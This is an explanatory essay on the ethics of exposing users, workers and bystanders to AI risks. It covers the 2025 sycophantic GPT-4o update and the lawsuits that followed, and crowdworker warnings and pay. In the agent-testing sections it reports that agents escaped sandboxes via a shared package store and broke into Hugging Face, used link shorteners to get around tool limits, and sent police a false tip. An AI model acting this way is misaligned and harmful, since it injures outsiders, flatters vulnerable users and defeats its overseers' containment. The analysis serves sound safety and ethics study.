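OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. Results were generally good on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

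Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said it felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good numbers and launched because the users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the new training signal also rewarded. A model trained to earn those ratings will do well on such a test whether its answers have become more useful or only more flattering.

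| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began sending out the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored use and feedback, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Published a first explanation |
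| Friday, May 2 | Published the fuller account |

OpenAI's first explanation, available on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Longterm Wiki's copy of it says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a fault that harmed one user in 100,000 could have hurt up to 5,000 people. OpenAI's account does not estimate the actual number. The company had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, so users had no particular reason to distrust the model's suddenly enthusiastic responses.

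According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. Gillespie and colleagues describe red teamers adopting much the same persona. In this case a member of the public ran the test after the release, when someone who was really ill could have received the same reply.

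OpenAI promised to treat faults in personality, honesty and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results are good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try models before launch, though only "in some cases". Of these measures, the alpha phase comes closest to informed consent. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance in April, but the company did not announce until October that tests for it would become standard for future models.

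### Counting users in distress

OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number out of 800 million |
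|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would count some people twice.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic for reasons unrelated to software, and some will mention it to a chatbot they already use. Others may turn to ChatGPT because they are in distress. OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who did not use ChatGPT, and it did not report its users' mental health before they started using it.

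The detection software also makes mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations. Suppose 0.1 percent of users really show signs of suicidal planning, and the software catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. It would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 wrongly. The total would match OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but nearly half would be errors. Software that raised fewer false alarms but missed more people could make the reported share too low.

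None of this shows that ChatGPT did no harm, either. Its answers are better evidence about the product than the number of distressed users. After an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI estimated that answers about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65 percent less often than those of the August version. Clinicians who rated answers in difficult conversations on those subjects found that the updated model gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the topics they reviewed, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, by OpenAI's standards, the older models had given people in possible danger many poor answers that a better model could avoid.

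### The lawsuits

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. The faulty update rolled out two weeks later, so it can't have contributed to his death. Raine had been using earlier versions of ChatGPT since the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025.

In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI let the conversations continue after its monitoring had repeatedly flagged his messages. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". One of their legal theories is strict product liability, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired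 by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Under this theory, claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, which had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one answer and give dangerous information in another. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. If a court accepted this defense, the users least able to protect themselves would bear the risk of a faulty safeguard.

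A San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others in February 2026. His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put all 12 on hold until the courts assigned a trial judge. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed it. Five of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In one of these cases, the plaintiffs challenge iterative deployment itself. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, describe OpenAI's business strategy as "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens".

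The courts have not decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a separate case over a murder-suicide go ahead, ruling only that it did not have to wait for a similar case in state court.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over ChatGPT's safety. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and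 assisted suicide and violence. They also present its sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

A consumer protection case depends largely on what a company told the public and what it knew. A state may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, though the rules vary. OpenAI's account of the April update could help either side. In it, OpenAI describes the flattery as an accident of training that the company reversed within days, but also admits that it put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts.

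OpenAI replied to the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the company introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026 and that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The states also object to OpenAI's autonomous agents, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how the company tested them, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

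### New technology as an experiment on society

Courts look at one injury or one misleading claim at a time. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) asks whether a company should have released a product the way it did. He argues that introducing a technology that people have little practical experience with amounts to an experiment on society, even if its makers don't think of it as one.

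Van de Poel's argument starts from a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is hard. Better forecasting helps, but surprises remain, so he favors introducing a technology gradually, watching its effects and adjusting it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that discusses his work, asks why nobody expected Apple to test the iPhone as thoroughly as a new cancer drug.

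Van de Poel and OpenAI largely agree up to this point, but he wants anyone who experiments on society to meet 16 conditions, which he adapts from the ethics of medical research. He asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with protections for individuals. He doesn't rely on individual consent because nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect, giving each of them a veto could block large benefits, and the facts people would need to consent sometimes don't exist yet. The conditions are duties that stronger moral reasons can override, so a release that fails one is not automatically wrong.

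| Condition | The April 2025 update | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first | OpenAI ran no launch test for sycophancy | No |
| Scale up deliberately | A small user trial, then a full rollout in two days | Barely |
| Monitor the effects | Staff recognized the fault within two days of the full rollout | Largely |
| Be able and willing to stop | OpenAI restored the old version in about a day | Yes |
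| Inform the people involved | OpenAI did not announce the update | No |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | OpenAI decided alone | No |
| Protect vulnerable people | Tests covered questions about suicide, but not flattery of a troubled user | Partly |
| Reverse the harm or compensate for it | OpenAI withdrew the update but announced no compensation | Partly |

OpenAI did best at withdrawing the new model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, which a carmaker can't do with a faulty brake. But restoring the old model did not undo anything users had already done on the new one's advice, such as quitting a medicine. The size of the rollout therefore matters more, and OpenAI handled that badly, moving from a small trial to all users within two days.

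Some philosophers would use the word "experiment" more narrowly. Sven Ove Hansson stresses the difference between experiments and other observations, according to *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection on the subject. By the usual scientific standard, the A/B test was an experiment because OpenAI could compare users who had the update with users who didn't. The full rollout exposed far more people, but it wasn't an experiment by that standard and was a worse way to learn how the update affected them, since it left no one without the update to compare them with.

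### Faults that appear only at scale

OpenAI can fairly reply that some faults are too rare for a small trial to find. For example, 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. If an update raised that share by a tenth, to 0.165 percent, a trial would need about 1.1 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Other faults develop slowly. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, a failure that a test of short exchanges would miss.

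Delaying a safer model also harms users. Suppose that one in 20 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, or 60,000 people, got a poor answer each week from the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI replaced in October 2025. If the new version spared 65 percent of them, another month of testing would have meant about 156,000 more poor answers. Nobody could identify the people who received those answers or sue on their behalf, so a cautious regulator could easily overlook them.

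This defense applies much better to the October update, which was meant to make ChatGPT safer, than to the April one. There is no sign that anyone in danger was waiting for a more agreeable GPT-4o, and the previous version still worked. Finding the fault did not require 500 million users either. A few testers had sensed something wrong before launch, and a test for sycophancy would probably have shown them what it was.

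Even when detecting a fault takes a large trial, the trial doesn't have to include every user. Two groups of 1.1 million people would together be less than half a percent of the people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. OpenAI could have kept the update to a trial of that size for a few weeks and counted signs of distress as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It could recruit users for such a trial through its opt-in alpha phase, but people in crisis, whose reactions the company most needs to see, are probably less likely to volunteer.

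## Agent tests that reached people outside the laboratory

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. An agent that fills in a form or breaks into a server has already acted, whereas bomb-making instructions that a tester gets from a chatbot can't hurt anyone unless somebody follows them.

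Developers therefore run many agent tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In 2026 several sandboxes failed, and some other tests deliberately used the live internet. Unlike ChatGPT's users, the people and companies these agents reached had no connection to the tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. In each task, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

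Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, then used a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

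Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days without payment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring software would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI later confirmed that its version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. METR's conclusion fits the evidence better, though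 its staff relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it anyway. A few declined, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

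### What the outsiders lost

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took a private file from one user's account and copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. They got in using login credentials that other people had accidentally left exposed online.

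Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the attacker was an autonomous AI system but that nobody yet knew which model powered it. The company had rebuilt servers, hired forensic specialists and informed the police, and its staff had worked around the clock. It advised all users to replace their access tokens. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The attacking agents had no such safeguards. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an openly available model on its own machines.

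On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security software raised an alarm about the agents on July 19, and the next day its staff connected them with the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this on July 21. In later updates to the announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. The account holders would then depend on those services to tell them.

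Neither OpenAI's July announcement nor its August account mentions paying anyone. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defense and helped with the investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for much more, including $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The computing power would help protect against future attacks, but it would not compensate a user whose file the agents had already taken.

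### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

OpenAI's own chronology helps the state. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the package store. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, then resumed cyber tests on July 7, four days before the break-in.

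In August, before the suit, OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". But it also said that the agents' actions were unintended and that they had escaped through flaws unknown even to the software's maker. The managers who handled the July 5 alert did not know how much the agents were communicating. That may explain why OpenAI restarted the tests, but it also suggests that warnings were not reaching the people who could stop the tests. If a court accepts that some kind of escape was foreseeable, the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted the exact flaw.

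### Claude on real websites

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behavior. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Any customers described in those rows would have to rely on the company to tell them about the breach.

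A second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), appeared on October 9 and covered less severe behavior. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as "minimal".

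One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. On July 18, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which described a killing. The model used the tip form to report that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but allowed it to submit other forms.

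The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay "unacceptable"; press reports put it at two months. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

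Anthropic's word "minimal" fairly describes what happened in Philadelphia but understates the risk. The tip did little damage because it landed in the spam folder, and Anthropic had no control over that. If it had reached the inbox, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or told a family about a new lead.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It said the suspension would last until it had confirmed that its monitoring could reliably catch such behavior.

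### People nobody can ask

Medical ethicists have thought about people in this position for longer than AI companies have. *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005), by the McGill University bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, discussed them. For example, someone who pauses HIV treatment for a study may infect a partner who never enrolled. Seema Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues returned to the problem in *Bystander Risk, Social Value, and Ethics of Human Research* (2018), after scientists proposed infecting volunteers with Zika, a virus that can spread through sex and harm a fetus. In *Risk to Study Nonparticipants* (2018), Nir Eyal and colleagues argued for a regular procedure to deal with such risks.

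Researchers can sometimes find a volunteer's partner and ask for consent, but they can't ask a stranger whom the partner will meet next month. Getting consent is even harder in agent tests, because doctors largely know how a virus spreads, while an agent chooses its actions during the test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that appeared nowhere in the test. Anthropic could not have asked that company's permission, and it could have asked the Philadelphia police only if it had first checked which pages the software would select.

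If bystanders can't refuse a risk, the people who create it need to contain the test, limit the danger, tell those affected and pay for the damage. This holds even if everyone benefits from safer AI and so has a reason to accept a small risk. People also accept the risk of living near a road, but drivers still have to follow speed limits, carry insurance and stay at the scene of an accident.

### Containment

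In a Zika study, containment could mean keeping volunteers in a clinic until they are no longer infectious. OpenAI's equivalent was the sandbox, which depended on a package store that many agents shared. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

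Leaving the monitors off is hard to defend on scientific grounds because, unlike a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, a monitor that only alerts a person does not change the result of a hacking test unless that person stops the test. But monitoring protects outsiders only if somebody acts on the alert, which OpenAI's staff did not do on June 27. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

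In the Philadelphia test, the main safeguard against the model contacting the police was a list of instructions. Software that let the model fill in a form but not submit it would have been more reliable, for the same reason that ventilation ranks above respirators in the hierarchy of controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its testing environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might still miss a false tip, because the Philadelphia model was supposed to be on the web and was using an ordinary form.

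### Limits on risk

A small risk per run can become a large one when a company runs enough tests. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 50,000 runs would produce about two break-ins. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but the agents at OpenAI did not act independently. Once one had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others could follow its instructions. A company that sets a limit for each run therefore also needs a limit on how many agents can share a system, and a rule for stopping all of them at once.

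OpenAI could also have reduced the risk by changing the tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Removing them all would make the test less useful, because tasks that no earlier model could solve are good for detecting new abilities. OpenAI could instead keep them and reward agents for reporting that a task looks impossible, which it says it now does in training.

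How much risk is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the test. Knowing whether a model can break into computers helps a developer decide which safeguards the model needs before release, and that may justify some risk to outsiders if the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Having a model practice on random web pages is a weaker reason to expose a murder investigation to false evidence, especially when Anthropic could have excluded police and emergency websites with little effort.

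### Notice

Notifying people can't prevent the first injury, but it lets them change their passwords, check their records or disregard a false tip. It matters most when the victims don't know that anything has happened. Anthropic had reached two of its three affected organizations by July 30, and neither had detected the intrusion.

| Test | When agents reached outsiders | When the company told them | Delay |
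|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7–9 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | From July 27 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | By September 9 | More than six months |
| Anthropic's web-page tasks | July 18 | October 7 | 81 days |

Anthropic's search in July missed the fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the overlooked transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

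Most of the delay occurred because Anthropic had not checked its logs. It began its July review on a Thursday, found the three incidents on Friday and notified the organizations on Monday. By then the earliest incident was about three months old. A promise to report incidents within a few days of discovery would have helped these victims little unless the company had also promised to check its logs promptly. Hugging Face heard sooner, but largely because it had caught the intruders itself and published what it knew.

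Anthropic deserves credit for reporting break-ins that the victims might never have discovered. Heavy penalties for every disclosed incident could discourage other companies from searching their logs. Regulators could reduce that danger by punishing companies more severely for reporting late or failing to report than for an accident they report promptly.

### Compensation

Hugging Face can calculate much of its loss in money, including the forensic specialists' fees and the staff time spent rebuilding servers. To recover that money in court, it might have to prove that OpenAI was careless. A no-fault scheme like workers' compensation would remove that requirement, and the case for one seems even stronger here because Hugging Face, unlike an injured worker who accepted a job, never agreed to take part. OpenAI chose to run the test and was in a much better position than Hugging Face to insure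 against its failure.

Money would help the Philadelphia police less, who lost perhaps a few hours searching their records. In their statement, they asked technology companies to prevent false submissions. If the tip had misled an investigation, it would be hard to determine what Anthropic owed the victim's family, and harder to prove that the tip had delayed the case.

### Do realistic tests need real networks?

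Some testers would object that strict containment makes results less useful. Real websites change without warning, contain errors and have defenses that a simulation may lack. An agent that does well in a simulation might fail or behave worse on the live internet. A model may also detect the simulation and act differently, so a developer could release a dangerous agent because it did well on a test it had recognized.

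The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents live internet access in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. A perfect simulation might have revealed the same tendency, but nobody can be sure a simulation is good enough without comparing it to real conditions. AISI has since stopped giving agents this access by default.

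The objection does not excuse the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, because both companies had meant to keep those agents off the internet. Anthropic's case also shows a danger in combining a simulation with a live connection. Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from weak clues, including the system's 2026 date, that its environment was simulated. It might have stopped if its instructions had described the environment correctly.

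In tests of ordinary web tasks, developers can keep much of the realism without involving strangers. An agent can read live pages while software sends any form it completes to a copy of the site. The test then omits anything that would have happened after the real site replied, such as a follow-up question from a person. For hacking tests, developers can first get a company's written consent, as penetration testers do. A hospital, for instance, could let agents attack a duplicate of its network with invented patient records. The hospital's consent would cover only its own machines, so the developer would still have to contain the test, because an agent that got out could reach people who had not consented.

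## What consent and pay the exposed are owed

The eight cases give these answers to the five questions.

| Case | Who faced the danger | What they knew beforehand | Could they refuse? | Pay | Who answered for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's moderators | Contractors' staff in the US and Kenya | Many recruits in Africa saw adverts for other jobs | Hardly, for those who had moved to Kenya | About $2.20 an hour in Nairobi, $28,800 a year for some in the US | Facebook settled in the US; Kenyan courts haven't ruled |
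| OpenAI's labelers | Sama's staff in Nairobi | Their pay included a supplement for explicit text | On paper, but at a cost in pay | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Nobody so far; OpenAI said it was Sama's responsibility |
| Paid red teamers | Crowdworkers, staff and interns | Anthropic warned its crowdworkers | Anthropic's crowdworkers easily, junior staff less so | About $15 to $20 an hour for Anthropic's crowdworkers | Unclear; Mechanical Turk rules out workers' compensation |
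| Korean experiment | 20 people from a stereotyped group | The risks, which researchers explained twice | Yes, on full pay | $15.20 to $19 an hour | The researchers, who gave them contacts for free counseling |
| Tests for illegal or dangerous material | Staff, outside researchers and volunteers | The subject, though the law is often unclear | Volunteers could; for staff it depends on the employer | Varies | Testers themselves may face prosecution |
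| Reddit and therapy experiments | Forum users and people seeking help | Reddit's users nothing, Therabot's volunteers the main facts | Therabot's volunteers could, Reddit's users couldn't | Nothing for Reddit's users | The University of Zurich warned the lead researcher |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT's users | Nothing about the update | Only by not using ChatGPT | Nothing | OpenAI withdrew the update; lawsuits over ChatGPT are pending |
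| Agent tests | Hugging Face, its users, police and others | Nothing | No | Nothing | Developers notified victims; California's suit is pending |

In most of these cases, the people who knew least about the danger also had the least chance to refuse it and were paid the least. Reddit's users and the owners of the servers that agents broke into knew nothing about it and were paid nothing. Labelers in Nairobi knew a little more, but they could lose part of their income if they refused. The Korean volunteers knew the most, could stop and still receive full pay, and earned around ten times a Nairobi labeler's wage.

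This pattern has several exceptions. Facebook's American moderators worked for contractors, like those in Nairobi, yet won a settlement. People who test whether image generators produce child abuse imagery know exactly what they are looking for and still risk prosecution. Hugging Face had no warning, but it had the experts to find the intruders. Some Korean volunteers were distressed despite good consent, so consent doesn't settle what someone is owed after an injury.

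Warnings and pay matter to people who take on the work, whether as employees, crowdworkers or volunteers. Bystanders cannot be asked for consent, so they need containment and prompt notice instead.

### How much a warning tells workers

*Locating Risk*, by Alice Qian of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues, opens with a scenario pieced together from reported cases. A crowdworker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations", expecting ordinary chats, and finds messages to a suicide hotline. The worker finishes the task, can't sleep for days and writes to the person who posted it, wishing there had been a warning.

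Researchers interviewed 23 task designers, who write and post jobs involving harmful content on platforms like Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities. Some had company guidelines, but few faced any penalty for ignoring them, so most relied on their own judgment. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen how ugly the internet can be. Another went through examples with colleagues to agree on how much harm was acceptable.

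Some designers thought an accurate description of the task was enough warning. Others hinted at the content with a keyword such as "toxicity" or a line about possibly controversial material. A few said explicitly that the task contained hate speech or stereotypes, or warned that it could cause "fear and depression".

For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian's team held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. The researchers met each person separately, partly so that workers could speak freely about the people who pay them. They showed participants sample warnings with different amounts of detail and discussed how much control workers should have. The level of detail and the level of control are independent, so a platform could combine a detailed warning with no way to opt out.

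| Level | What the warning contains | What the worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A label such as "sensitive" or "explicit" | Nothing, because there is no opt-out |
| Medium | The category of content, its format and keywords | Agree or decline after reading the warning |
| High | Examples and a severity rating | Block particular kinds of content |

For the hotline task, a low-level warning would mention sensitive content. A medium one would add that the task consists of text about suicide and self-harm, and a detailed one would include a sample message with a severity rating. The low-level warning is close to useless, because the designers disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One took it to mean workers' private information, while another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix.

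An executive at one platform suggested giving workers the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content. Odds are more helpful than an adjective if workers also know how many items they will see. If the figure applies to each item, someone who labels 500 should expect about five harmful ones and has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing none.

Many designers feared that this much detail would scare workers away. A smaller pool slows a project and may also skew the data, because people who decline a task about racism may judge racism differently from those who accept. A warning can also influence the answers, since a labeler who has just read that a task contains hate speech may find more of it. One designer in *Locating Risk* chose not to recruit through Prolific's filter for people willing to do sensitive tasks, because the study needed workers who would react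 to the content.

The worry that warnings will bias answers is legitimate for some tasks, but designers can usually name the subject without hinting at the right answer. The worry about losing workers is a much weaker excuse, because if people would refuse a task once they knew what was in it, those who accept it without knowing haven't consented. Saying nothing may not produce better data either. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and workers tell one another on forums which clients to avoid. Neither study measured how many workers a detailed warning drives away.

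### When refusal is real

A warning helps only workers who can act on it. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, some workers wanted filters that block whole categories of content, while others preferred to judge each task by its warning because a filter would also hide paid work. One designer expected most workers to turn such a filter on, which would leave researchers short of participants. If the designer is right, many workers now do tasks they would rather avoid.

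People don't always know their limits in advance. One worker realized only after seeing a violent fight in a task that they never wanted to see anyone injured again. Workers therefore need to be able to leave a task after starting it. A designer in *Locating Risk* told workers they could leave at any time without negative effects, but those who left lost their pay. In the other study, a worker said of a task that became more and more stressful, "I had no option than to complete it".

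Suppose a one-hour task pays $12 and a description of torture appears after 50 minutes. A worker who stops there loses the full $12 if the client pays only for finished tasks, but only $2 if the client pays for time worked. Several workers asked for this kind of partial payment, and one designer was willing to offer it because unfinished answers can still be useful.

The platform executive proposed letting workers answer either one harmful question or five harmless ones for the same pay. If each question takes a minute, refusing the harmful one takes four extra minutes, which most people could spare. But the platform would need a large supply of harmless questions, and one worker said it was already almost impossible to avoid explicit content.

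Designers also hear too little from workers who quit a task. One platform showed its feedback form only to workers who had finished, so those who found a task unbearable had no chance to explain why. One designer got around this by adding a form that popped up whenever someone tried to quit.

Someone who needs the income can still consent. Otherwise no poor person could validly accept any job, and protecting poor people would mean shutting them out of paid work. The important questions are what a worker loses by refusing and who decides that. An employer doesn't set a labeler's rent, but it decides whether she loses a bonus, a good rating or her job for skipping a passage. She is free to refuse when she can skip it, keep her pay for the hours already worked and move to other tasks without a mark on her record.

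Extra pay for disturbing work complicates consent because refusing explicit material means losing the bonus, as it did for OpenAI's labelers in Nairobi. The best remedy is a basic wage that people can live on without the bonus.

All the participants in *Worker Discretion Advised* lived in the United States, Britain or the European Union, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to volunteer. A labeler in Nairobi who supports a family is less free to refuse than most of the participants were.

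### What a known danger is worth

An employer can set hazard pay by multiplying the chance of an injury by its cost. For example, if a job carries a 5 percent chance, over 1,000 hours, of an illness that costs $20,000 in treatment and lost earnings, the expected cost is $1,000, or $1 an hour. Hazard pay at that rate would add 50 percent to a wage of $2 an hour and 5 percent to a wage of $20 an hour.

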